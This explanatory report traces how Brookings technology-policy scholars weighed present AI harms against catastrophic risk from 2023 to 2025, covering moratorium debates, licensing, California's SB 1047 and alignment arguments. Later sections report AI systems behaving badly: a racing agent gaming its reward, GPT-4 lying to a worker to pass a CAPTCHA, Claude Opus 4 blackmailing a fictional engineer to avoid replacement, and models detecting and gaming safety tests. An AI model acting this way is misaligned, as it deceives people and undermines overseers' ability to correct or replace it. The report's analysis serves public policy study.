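# The Brookings Center for Technology Innovation on present harms and catastrophic AI risk

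## The center and its response to the warnings of 2023

The Center for Technology Innovation (CTI) is the technology policy center of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C. Nicol Turner Lee directs the center, which is part of Brookings's Governance Studies program. Brookings says that it founded the center in 2010 and that the center's subjects range from broadband and patents to digital medicine and the regulation of new technologies.

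CTI scholars wrote about AI well before chatbots reached the public. In *Algorithmic bias detection and mitigation*, Turner Lee, Resnick and Barton (2019) defined bias as outcomes that are systematically worse for one group when no relevant difference between groups justifies the harm. Their examples included an Amazon recruiting program that marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and two commercial face-analysis products that got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong about a third of the time. They wanted civil rights law to cover such digital practices.

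Besides Turner Lee, the center's main writers on AI include Darrell West, Mark MacCarthy, Cameron Kerry, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and John Villasenor, who teaches engineering, law and public policy at UCLA. Every Brookings publication carries a notice that the views in it are solely those of its authors, so CTI itself has no position on AI risk, though its scholars do. According to a note under Wheeler's *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023), Google, Microsoft and Meta give Brookings unrestricted money, but no donation influenced the findings.

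Other Brookings units also publish on AI. Economic Studies hosted the webinar *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), about the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative is also separate from CTI. Chris Meserole directed it in 2023, and Elham Tabassi is a member.

Much of the dispute is about which dangers deserve attention. Present harms are those AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, fraud, surveillance and disinformation. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass casualties or very large economic damage, through misuse or malfunction. Existential risk, the extreme case, is the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

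### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable by outsiders, and labs and independent experts would use it to write shared safety protocols. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 1,000 people had signed.

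The extinction statement followed on May 30. Its single sentence ranks the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and proposes no policy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signers. In the same release, the organization called it "crucial" to address the harms people already feel from AI, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use among them.

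No CTI scholar appears to have published an essay in 2023 about the extinction statement itself, perhaps because it was a single sentence that proposed no policy. *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, did criticize the statement phrase by phrase. The pause letter contained a proposal, and CTI's first reply addressed that proposal directly.

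### Villasenor on a moratorium

Meserole, working elsewhere at Brookings, had reached a similar position a few days earlier. In *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), he, Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute wrote that the pause most needed was "one on dystopian AI thinking". They preferred to manage the risks with existing law and add new tools as new weaknesses appeared.

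Villasenor's essay, *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* (2023), came out on April 11 and is drier and more legal. He accepts that companies and universities may decide for themselves how fast to work on AI, but he opposes a moratorium imposed by the US government, which the letter proposed only as a fallback. Some of his objections also apply to a voluntary pause, but a reader could accept most of the essay and still want the labs to stop on their own.

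He first argues that a halt would delay the benefits AI will bring to drug development, diagnosis, weather forecasting and education, along with others that nobody can foresee. This is true, but the loss would be smaller than it sounds, because the letter would have left every existing system in use, and much of the AI then used in medicine and forecasting was far smaller than GPT-4. His better examples are legal services and education, where a more capable language model might have made a difference within months.

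The legal objection is stronger. No federal or state body had clear authority to order a halt. The Federal Trade Commission, which exists to protect competition, would have had to tell competitors to stop and restart together. Congress could legislate under its power over interstate commerce, but that power has limits. Villasenor also saw a "good (though untested)" argument that the First Amendment protects training a model on lawfully gathered data. He expected an immediate court challenge to any moratorium.

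He also asked how a law would define the forbidden work. Somebody would have to choose a measure of size and a threshold, and decide whether the ban covered techniques that make smaller systems more powerful. As the six months ran out, some people would press for an extension, some for an end and some for different rules, and companies would be unable to plan hiring or research in the meantime. The moratorium would not bind foreign developers, so they would carry on and the United States would lose ground.

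Villasenor also wrote that enforcement would be difficult. The federal government lacked the staff to verify compliance and would end up asking firms and universities to certify themselves, with no easy way even to list who had to certify. Unless a whistleblower came forward, violations would be "nearly impossible to detect". He contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which require uranium and centrifuges that are hard to get and have few uses, whereas data and computing power are "readily accessible" and have countless innocent uses.

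That is true of computing in general but much less true of the computing the letter was about. Training a model beyond GPT-4 took thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months. Few companies design such chips, even fewer can manufacture them, and the data centers that house them use enough electricity to be noticed. A government could require sellers to record who buys advanced chips in bulk and require large data centers to report their biggest training runs. Villasenor's colleague Wheeler recognized this scarcity two months later, when he described computing power as a barrier that keeps newcomers out of AI.

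Tracking chips would not be enough on its own. Buyers can resell or smuggle them, and a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing, so inspectors would also need records from inside the data center. Better training methods also let later developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. The United States had no such register in April 2023, so Villasenor was probably right that the government could not have verified a six-month pause that spring. But the obstacle was largely a lack of records and authority, which a government can acquire, though he presented it as inherent to AI.

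Villasenor's essay does not estimate how likely the feared outcomes are. He lists the drawbacks of a halt and the difficulties of running one, and concludes that the country does better to stay ahead and use what it learns to reduce the risks. Readers who think the danger is small will find this sufficient, but those who think it is large will treat his objections as work to be done, such as passing a statute, defining a threshold and negotiating with other governments. His points about law and enforcement cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about the size of the risk.

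### The Senate hearing and the case for present harms

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus of New York University. West published his account, *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023), the next day. It opens with the problems that worried him: harmful content, disinformation, political favoritism, racial bias, lack of transparency, effects on the workforce and theft of intellectual property. He expected many people to make fake videos and audio for the 2024 elections.

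West was open to regulation and wrote sympathetically about the speakers' ideas, which included labels on AI-generated material, outside audits of models, stricter rules for riskier uses and perhaps licenses for some of them. He also thought it might be time for a new federal agency, since separate rules for finance, health, housing and other sectors would produce a "Tower of Babel". His list does not include extinction or loss of control, although the pause letter was less than two months old. He comes closest when he quotes the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, on dystopias that were "no longer fantasies of science fiction", but he reports that Blumenthal's top concerns were disinformation, housing discrimination and deepfake videos.

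MacCarthy used nearly the same phrase to make the opposite point. In *Around the halls: What should the regulation of generative AI look like?* (2023), a collection of short comments by CTI scholars, he warned policymakers against "science fiction fantasies" of AI programs that become conscious and escape human control. He wrote that "not a dime of public money" should go to such speculation while scammers were using AI to break existing laws. His first priority was money for the agencies that enforce those laws. The Senate hearing was "last week" according to the introduction, so he probably wrote before the extinction statement appeared, although a Harvard Kennedy School listing dates the collection June 5.

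MacCarthy's is the bluntest dismissal by a CTI scholar that year, but it addresses an easy version of the worry, because the usual argument doesn't depend on consciousness. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out that argument in steps. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a system to do. A capable system with a faulty goal has reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with almost any goal. If the system becomes far more capable than people, they may be unable to correct it. Each step can be doubted without mentioning consciousness. The paper also describes a separate route, in which a malicious person uses AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. MacCarthy's objection doesn't apply to this route because it doesn't require an AI that acts independently.

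### Wheeler's three groups of abuses

Wheeler's essay of June 15 developed the preference for present harms more fully. He began with executives asking for regulation. Altman had told the Senate he wanted a licensing agency and nine days later said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's AI Act. Wheeler complained that federal law moves at an industrial-era pace, while AI companies were releasing products months apart. He did not trust those companies to write their own rules in the meantime, because he had watched online platforms do so for 20 years.

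Wheeler sorted the problems by how familiar they were. Old-fashioned abuses are crimes and wrongs that AI makes easier to commit. A scammer can clone a relative's voice from three seconds of audio, and hiring software can discriminate without anyone intending it. Existing statutes cover these abuses, and Wheeler praised four federal agencies for announcing that they would apply them to AI. He took their approach as a model for all AI oversight. This approach, called effects-based regulation, focuses more on what a system does to people than on the technology itself.

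Wheeler next addressed the ongoing digital abuses, which no one had brought under control even before generative AI. Companies collect personal data, use it to hold their markets, and spread misinformation they take no editorial responsibility for. In his view, AI makes all this worse, and the leading companies are the ones that had already built up the data and computing power. He named Google, Meta and Microsoft, which the note under his essay lists as donors, as companies whose privacy-invading practices created the problem. The essay is hard to read as a favor to these donors, though it does not prove that their donations have no effect at Brookings.

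The remaining issues fall under AI itself, the "unknowns". Wheeler wrote that debate about dystopian effects "should not be permitted to derail or distract" decisions about what companies are building now and in the near future. He added that those decisions determine the long-term consequences as well as the near-term ones. Although he ranked dystopian fears below these decisions, he also wrote that such fears should encourage people to keep AI under supervised human control.

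Wheeler proposed a legal duty of care for the unknowns, which would oblige a company to identify and reduce the harm its product might do, together with transparency, safety and responsibility. A new agency would put these into practice. It would pick a problem, set a deadline and publish a report on the behavior in question. A group from industry, civil society and government would then draft a code of conduct, which the agency could edit line by line, approve and enforce. An advisory group would monitor the results. Wheeler pointed to finance and the electricity grid, where industry bodies write rules under federal oversight. He thought this approach more promising than licensing, which he feared would protect the leading companies.

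The scheme suits fraud and discrimination, where victims exist and an agency can study what happened to them. It suits catastrophic risk less well, because the agency looks to effects, and in the worst cases the first clear effect would be the disaster. Wheeler partly anticipated this. He wanted academics, government and civil society to have access to models so they could spot new threats, and a duty of care applies before anyone gets hurt. But he did not say what tests a developer should run before release, or who could stop a release if the results were bad. The scheme offers statutes, agencies and examples for the first two groups, but only principles and a procedure for the third.

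### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Wheeler advised against letting the debate distract people, while other writers in 2023 made the stronger claim that it does. Lajoie, Sridhar and two co-authors argued in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (2023) that this happens because institutions have finite attention and people take cues from one another about where to direct it. If that is right, the time a legislature spends on rogue superintelligence may leave less for biased hiring software. But that time might equally come from a subject unrelated to AI, or alarm about one danger might make people look harder at the others.

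Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, except for a control group, which read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely each outcome is and how large its impact would be.

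The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives Hoes and Gilardi's estimates for those ratings. The last column is the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

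| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February 2024 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June 2024 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May 2024 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
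| Impact | June 2024 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one estimate points toward distraction, the fall in perceived impact in May, and it did not recur in the larger experiment a month later. The only clear effect was in the opposite direction. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. For ordinary readers of headlines, the evidence is therefore against the distraction claim, at least over the few minutes such an experiment lasts, though months of coverage might have a different effect.

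Wheeler and MacCarthy, however, were worried about policymakers. A survey participant can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a committee chair has a fixed number of hearing days and an agency has a fixed budget, and lobbyists compete for both. A chair could be as concerned about biased software as before and still give an open hearing slot to superintelligence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also makes this distinction, treating Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but not as an answer to what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Public ratings cannot answer that question, so researchers would have to count hearings, bills, staff and enforcement money before and after the warnings, and estimate what legislators would have done without them.

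Swoboda and colleagues address the institutional question more directly, though they rely on argument and example. They reconstruct the distraction claim from press articles and blog posts as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate, turns public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. They find little evidence that the talk caused any of the four. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives had influence long before. As for legislation, President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk.

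They judge the claim "largely unsupported" but concede that some distraction is possible, since a measure that reduces bias in training data may do nothing about a system with dangerous goals. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the group has a stake in the question. Their California example is also weaker than they suggest. The governor's veto does not show how much time the legislature had already spent on the bill, and the critics say time is scarce.

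CTI's own writings from 2023 offer some evidence about legislators, and it does not support the distraction claim. West watched senators question the head of OpenAI at the height of public alarm, and the concerns he listed afterward were disinformation, bias, privacy and jobs. This was a single hearing, held two weeks before the extinction statement, but it is the kind of occasion where distraction should have been visible. Wheeler's history also weighs against the claim. By his account, policymakers had failed for decades to deal with the harvesting of personal data, and nearly all of that failure came before the pause letter.

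## Licensing, safety science and California's frontier AI bill, 2023 to 2024

### Turner Lee's advice to the Senate

In the fall of 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine private meetings on AI, called AI Insight Forums. Turner Lee took part in the seventh, on November 29, about transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright. Her written statement, *Making AI more explainable to protect the public from individual and community harms* (2023), is mostly about people harmed by faulty AI systems. It cites the case of Porcha Woodruff, a pregnant woman whom Detroit police arrested in front of her family after a false facial recognition match. It also cites credit-scoring models that were 5 to 10 percent less accurate for lower-income families and minority borrowers than for others.

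Turner Lee ranked her three recommendations by urgency. Congress should immediately require disclosures that ordinary people can understand wherever a high-risk system makes decisions about them, with a federal privacy standard as the foundation. It should also consider a formal commission of officials, companies, academics and civil society groups to propose both voluntary guidance and binding law. Lastly, people harmed by AI should have a private right of action, which would let them sue the companies responsible without waiting for an agency. The disclosures and the lawsuits depend on each other, since a woman who doesn't know that software rejected her mortgage application can't sue over it. Turner Lee expected the threat of lawsuits to make developers look for bias before it harmed anyone.

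The statement does not discuss extinction or loss of control, partly because Schumer had given "doomsday scenarios" a separate session on December 6. In his opening statement for that session, the eighth forum (2023), he asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen or could surpass the smartest humans. Miller (2023) reports in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* that Schumer gave each of the 17 participants 30 seconds or less to estimate the probability of doom. None of the participants was from Brookings. Most of the other forums dealt with subjects such as the workforce, privacy and copyright. One of the nine forums was devoted to doomsday scenarios, which is a crude measure of a legislature's attention but gives little support to the claim that talk of extinction was crowding out everything else.

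The division between the two sessions was partly artificial. Schumer's June plan had grouped alignment, making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, with transparency and explainability. By the fall, alignment had moved to the doomsday session. Turner Lee mentioned in her statement how hard experts find it to understand why a model behaves as it does. A week later, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on extreme risks from AI, told Miller that avoiding loss of control would require understanding these systems more deeply. A reliable way to explain a model's behavior would help with both problems.

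### Wheeler's case against licensing

Altman wanted an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon proposed much the same. Wheeler objected briefly in June 2023 and responded in full on February 12, 2024, in *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*.

Wheeler starts with the two things a license does. It makes the licensed activity illegal for everyone else, and it lets a government attach duties to the permission, as Parliament did in 1552 when it licensed alehouses to control the disorder in them. He thinks the public needs the duties far more than the exclusion, and he sees no reason to impose them only on companies that hold licenses.

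His evidence comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which he chaired from 2013 to 2017. The FCC oversees more than three million radio spectrum licenses. Broadcast licenses originally carried expectations about fairness, competition and a diversity of voices. The industry got these expectations weakened or removed, while the licenses kept competitors out. Licensees also turned their economic power into political power and used that power for their own benefit.

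That is a serious warning about how licensing can deteriorate, from someone who ran such a program, but it applies less to a safety license. The FCC has to limit the number of stations because two on the same frequency interfere with each other. A safety regulator could license every developer that passes its tests. The expense of passing would still favor rich companies, and they would probably lobby to keep it high, but there would be no shortage of licenses like the one that made spectrum licenses so valuable.

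Wheeler also objects that AI models aren't scarce. Anyone can download open models for free and modify them, and although they are smaller and weaker than the large companies' proprietary systems, they are good enough for many purposes. He compares them to pirate radio. While he was at the FCC, it shut down a station that consisted of a laptop connected to an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He argues that "pirate AI" would be just as easy to set up, so licensing the biggest models would not address much of the short-term harm to people.

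Wheeler is right about faked voices and videos, since small models can make them. But the comparison with pirate radio makes the regulator's job look easier than it is. A pirate station has to broadcast, so the FCC can send out vehicles to trace the signal and switch off the transmitter. A model running on a private computer gives off no such signal, and nobody can recall all the copies once people have downloaded them. If a future open model could help someone make a biological weapon, the best chance to prevent that would be before its release, and Wheeler's observation would then be a reason for some control at that stage.

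Wheeler named two "pressing fears" and wrote that oversight must reduce both. The first, which MacCarthy had called science fiction the previous year, was that people would lose control of the algorithms, which would then do bad things. The second was that society would lose control over how people use AI to do bad things. Wheeler accepted that the government could deal with some of these risks by regulating how the most powerful models operate. It could require red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its dangers, and he pointed out that President Biden's executive order had done so without licenses. He still wanted most regulation to address harmful results from any model, because he thought AI would "define our civilization long before the hypothetical apocalypse".

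Wheeler instead proposed that a new federal agency develop and enforce behavioral standards for everyone who offers AI, much as in his June 2023 plan. He called Altman's proposal for standards, an agency and a license "two-thirds of the right idea".

Wheeler used Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal, to show how rules about effects work. The FCC did not regulate how the toy was built, but it required the signal to stay within set limits. The example is more useful than Wheeler makes it, because manufacturers have to meet those limits before they sell a device. Effects-based regulation can therefore prevent harm, provided that a test predicts the effect. Engineers can check a toy's radio emissions against a limit, but in 2024 nobody had a comparably reliable test for whether a chatbot would help a novice make a pathogen.

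### The argument for acting before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) had argued for earlier intervention seven months before Wheeler's essay. Anton Korinek, one of the paper's main contributors, listed Brookings among his affiliations, so people within the institution disagreed about when to intervene. Other contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

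They argued that developers can't be sure what a new model can do. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills sometimes appear suddenly. Users discover more skills after release, for example by connecting the model to other software or telling it to reason step by step. Safeguards are also unreliable, because people keep finding requests that get around them. Models also spread beyond their intended users. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted it on several websites. Building such a system could cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a finished one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a dangerous model than could have built it.

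If this is right, rules about effects may come too late. Regulators can identify and oversee a bank that uses biased software, but they may be unable to do either with a criminal who has a leaked model. Anderljung and colleagues thought sector-specific rules were valuable but expected them to miss some of the most severe risks. They also noted that an agency can punish violations only after they happen, while licensing lets it act beforehand.

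They would have required licenses only for activities where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate. They thought licensing the systems of 2023 might be excessive. A license to release a model would resemble the approval a drug needs before sale. A separate license to develop one might also be necessary, because someone could steal a model before its release. They compared this development license to the certificate an experimental aircraft needs before test flights. Developers would check the model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, use the results to decide whether to release it, and keep monitoring it after release.

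Wheeler would agree with much of this, since he too wanted standards, testing of the strongest models and an agency able to enforce its rules. The difference is what happens when a red team finds something alarming and the company wants to release the model anyway. A licensing agency could refuse permission. Wheeler wanted red teams to "identify and address" risks, but his essay doesn't say who decides whether a company has addressed them, a question his plan of the previous June had also left open.

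He has the stronger argument on competition. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that regulation can strengthen established companies, and they suggested subsidies for smaller ones. But broadcast licensing also began with conditions meant to serve the public, and two of the paper's six main contributors worked for OpenAI, which might have benefited from a license that its competitors struggled to get.

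In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford agreed that licensing might entrench the leading companies, but they also advised against a new AI super-agency, which is close to what Wheeler wanted. They also doubted the bioweapons argument. In an exercise at MIT, chatbots had given students pointers toward a pandemic pathogen, but the Stanford group found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia.

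Later evidence has made that reply harder to defend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. This doesn't prove that the models could provide such help, but a check before release matters most when the danger can't be ruled out. Bengio and colleagues also report that such checks have become harder because models more often recognize that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. This weakens both a license based on test results and Wheeler's red-teaming.

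### Turner and Turner Lee on SB 1047

California's legislature took up the question in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill did not require developers to get a license, but it gave them duties to carry out before any harm occurred. It drew fierce opposition. On September 27, while the bill awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's decision, Joshua Turner, a former project assistant at CTI, and Turner Lee published *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024).

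The bill addressed catastrophes such as mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did more than $500 million in damage. It covered models trained with a very large amount of computing power costing over $100 million, and existing models that a developer had fine-tuned, or trained further, at a cost of over $10 million. Developers had to take reasonable care, which included writing and following a plan for testing the model, guarding it against theft and limiting its dangerous capabilities. They also had to publish a redacted version of the plan, submit to a yearly outside audit and be able to shut down every copy under their control. Turner and Turner Lee thought these duties mostly spelled out what negligence law already required.

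They identified four misrepresentations of the bill:

- **Proof of safety.** Opponents said that developers would have to guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. The text at that time asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Legislators later replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", which courts have interpreted for centuries. Turner and Turner Lee expected the change to bring less rigor but more legal certainty.
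- **Perjury.** Some critics, including the startup investor Y Combinator, spread the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. California convicts people of perjury only if they willfully state something they know to be false, so an honest mistake would not have counted. Legislators replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one anyway.
- **The shutdown requirement.** Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said that the "kill switch" would destroy open-source AI, because developers can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded.
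- **Who had to comply.** Li, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and others suggested that the bill would burden startups and small developers directly. The cost thresholds excluded nearly all of them.

Turner and Turner Lee conceded that Li's claim about shutdown was "more ambiguous" than the rest. A June amendment had limited the shutdown requirement in one place to copies "controlled by a developer", but elsewhere the requirement still applied to "a covered model" without qualification. A reader could fairly have taken that to include models already released to the public. The bill's final version fixed the wording.

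They also admitted that the bill would make open release harder in one respect. A jury might find that a company had failed to take reasonable care if it published a dangerous model without restrictions, since people could strip the safeguards from the open models of the day in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Their fourth correction was right about who had to comply, but many startups build on models that larger companies give away, and the bill would have affected those startups indirectly if the risk of liability had made the larger companies more cautious.

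An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general sue a company for negligent safety practices before any harm had occurred. After a request from Anthropic, legislators changed the bill so that the state could sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already happened. Turner and Turner Lee judged that the change "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. That puts Turner Lee, CTI's director, closer to Anderljung and colleagues than to Wheeler on when the state should act. Her Senate statement ten months earlier had shown little sign of this view.

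The essay asks Newsom to decide based on the bill's actual text and likely consequences, but does not ask him to sign it. He vetoed the bill two days later. According to the United States Studies Centre, he said that it overreached and put stringent standards on basic AI functions. Correcting the four claims did not address this objection, which was about the bill's design.

Newsom then commissioned expert advice from a group that included Li, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes, and on September 29, 2025, he signed a narrower law, SB 53. *What is California's AI safety law?*, which Alikhani and Kane wrote for Brookings's Center on Regulation and Markets rather than CTI, explains that the law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Alikhani and Kane say that no existing model had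 reached the law's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought a few already had.

### Okolo and the international safety report

While California was debating its bill, Chinasa Okolo, then a CTI fellow, helped write a scientific survey that covered both present harms and loss of control. Governments had commissioned it at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chaired the interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which came out in May 2024 with contributions from 75 experts.

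In *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* (2024), Okolo says her part analyzes bias and the neglect of non-Western languages and cultures. Developers train large language models mostly on English text that reflects Western cultures, so the models do worse on questions about other societies. She connects this to the global AI divide, in which a few Western countries and China do most of the advanced research, while other countries have less say over the technology and gain less from it. Poorer countries often lack the computing power, reliable electricity and trained people to catch up. The interim report cites an estimate that OpenAI was spending $700,000 a day just to run its systems in April 2023.

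The interim report puts both bias and loss of control under "risks from malfunctions", and the AI divide under systemic risks. Grouping the first two makes sense because in both cases a system does something its developers did not intend. Bengio's group called bias well evidenced and unsolved, but it judged that systems known at the time posed a negligible risk of loss of control, and it found experts divided about future systems.

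Its reasons for concern about those future systems were partly practical. Chatbots already adjusted their stated opinions to match a user's, regardless of the truth, because people rated such answers more highly. A more capable system might find more harmful ways to satisfy a goal without doing what its developers meant. Some mathematical models also support the usual argument that capable agents would gather resources and resist shutdown. But most of that work assumes a randomly chosen goal, while developers have considerable influence over what a system learns to pursue.

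The report also lists causes common to several risks, including how little developers understand about how their models work internally and how hard it is to make models reliably behave as intended. Progress on either could reduce both bias and the danger of losing control. Other remedies help with fewer risks. Training a model on more text in African languages, for instance, would make it fairer to people who speak those languages, but would not stop it from resisting shutdown.

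Okolo's own essay has a section on bias, another on the AI divide and a single sentence on loss of control, so her priorities still matched those of most of her CTI colleagues. She again helped write the full *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The 2026 edition, which she did not help write, covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage from its scope, and it has no section on the AI divide. People who complain that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms have this sort of displacement in mind, although Bengio and colleagues meant the narrower report to complement the work of other bodies, including a new United Nations scientific panel on AI.

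## The 2025 argument for dealing with existential risk later

In 2023, MacCarthy dismissed existential risk from AI as science fiction. His essay *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, published on July 11, 2025, takes the danger much more seriously and is the fullest treatment of it by a CTI scholar. He doesn't think policymakers should do much about the threat yet, but he writes that they must understand it, and that measures to protect people "will become necessary" as AI approaches general intelligence, the ability to match or surpass humans across most cognitive tasks.

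He argued that a generally intelligent system with badly specified goals would be extremely dangerous, and that nobody had solved the alignment problem. But he thought such a system was a long way off, and that money and attention were limited. He concluded that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms while ordinary alignment research continued. He was glad that the AI Action Summit in Paris that year had moved away from existential risk.

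MacCarthy's argument depends mostly on his claim that general intelligence is far off. Someone who agreed with him about the danger and the shortage of money, but expected general intelligence within five years, would spend that money quite differently. He rightly gives this question more space than any other. He says much less about the shortage of money, and he gives no figure for what anyone spends on existential risk and names no urgent program that lost money to it.

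### The examples, and whether tools do what they are told

MacCarthy explains the alignment problem through cases in which a system followed its instructions but didn't do what its developers wanted. In one, developers used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, to teach an agent to play a racing game. They rewarded it for points, assuming this would lead it to win. The agent instead learned to collect more points by going in circles, and it never finished the race.

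In another, researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person to get it past a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots. Although the researchers had not wanted it to lie, GPT-4 pretended to be a human with impaired vision, and a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit believed it.

His account of the blackmail test is less accurate. He writes that Anthropic's model sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down before it had completed its tasks. According to the system card, the safety report Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May 2025, the threat concerned the model's replacement, not an unfinished task. The company and the engineer were fictional. Opus 4 read emails implying that the engineer would soon replace it with another model, and its instructions were to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic designed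 the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it tended to choose milder ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

In one version, the emails described the new model as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values, and Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs. "Sometimes" is therefore too weak for the test, though an artificial test doesn't show how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The correct account of the test also supports MacCarthy's worry better than his own account does. He quotes Bengio's view that a system whose subgoal is survival creates "the most dangerous scenario", and a model that resists replacement is closer to that than one that acts to finish its work.

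The last example is imaginary and comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People tell a superintelligent system to make paper clips. It takes resources from everything else, predicts that people will try to stop it, and fights them. It probably wins because it is much smarter than they are. MacCarthy thinks the real cases were less alarming because the systems were narrow, so the damage stayed within one domain. That description fits the racing agent well but is odd for GPT-4 and Claude, which people were already using for programming, legal drafting and much else.

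MacCarthy also insists that AI systems are tools without purposes of their own, which "will do what human developers and deployers tell them to do". His own examples fit this claim only if "tell" covers more than explicit instructions. The racing agent did follow its reward, but nobody instructed GPT-4 to lie or Opus 4 to blackmail anyone. Developers train a language model and then test it to find out what it does, rather than writing its behavior line by line.

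More careful instructions would not be enough to fix this, because the reason Swoboda and colleagues give for a capable system to avoid shutdown applies even when its goal is good. MacCarthy accepts this when he quotes Bengio saying that a generally intelligent system would form its own subgoals. So he could say that an AI system has no purposes until people train it, but not that it will then do only what they tell it. His claim that general intelligence would be dangerous depends on the system being able to do things they didn't tell it to do.

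### The evidence that general intelligence was remote

MacCarthy was arguing against a view common in the AI industry, which he takes from a June 2024 essay by the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. On this view, models improve as developers add data, parameters and computing power, make algorithms more efficient, and use techniques such as letting a model reason in steps. People who hold this view often point out that exponential growth becomes visible suddenly. If someone pours water into the bed of Lake Michigan and doubles the amount every 18 months, almost none is visible after 60 years, but the lake is full after 85.

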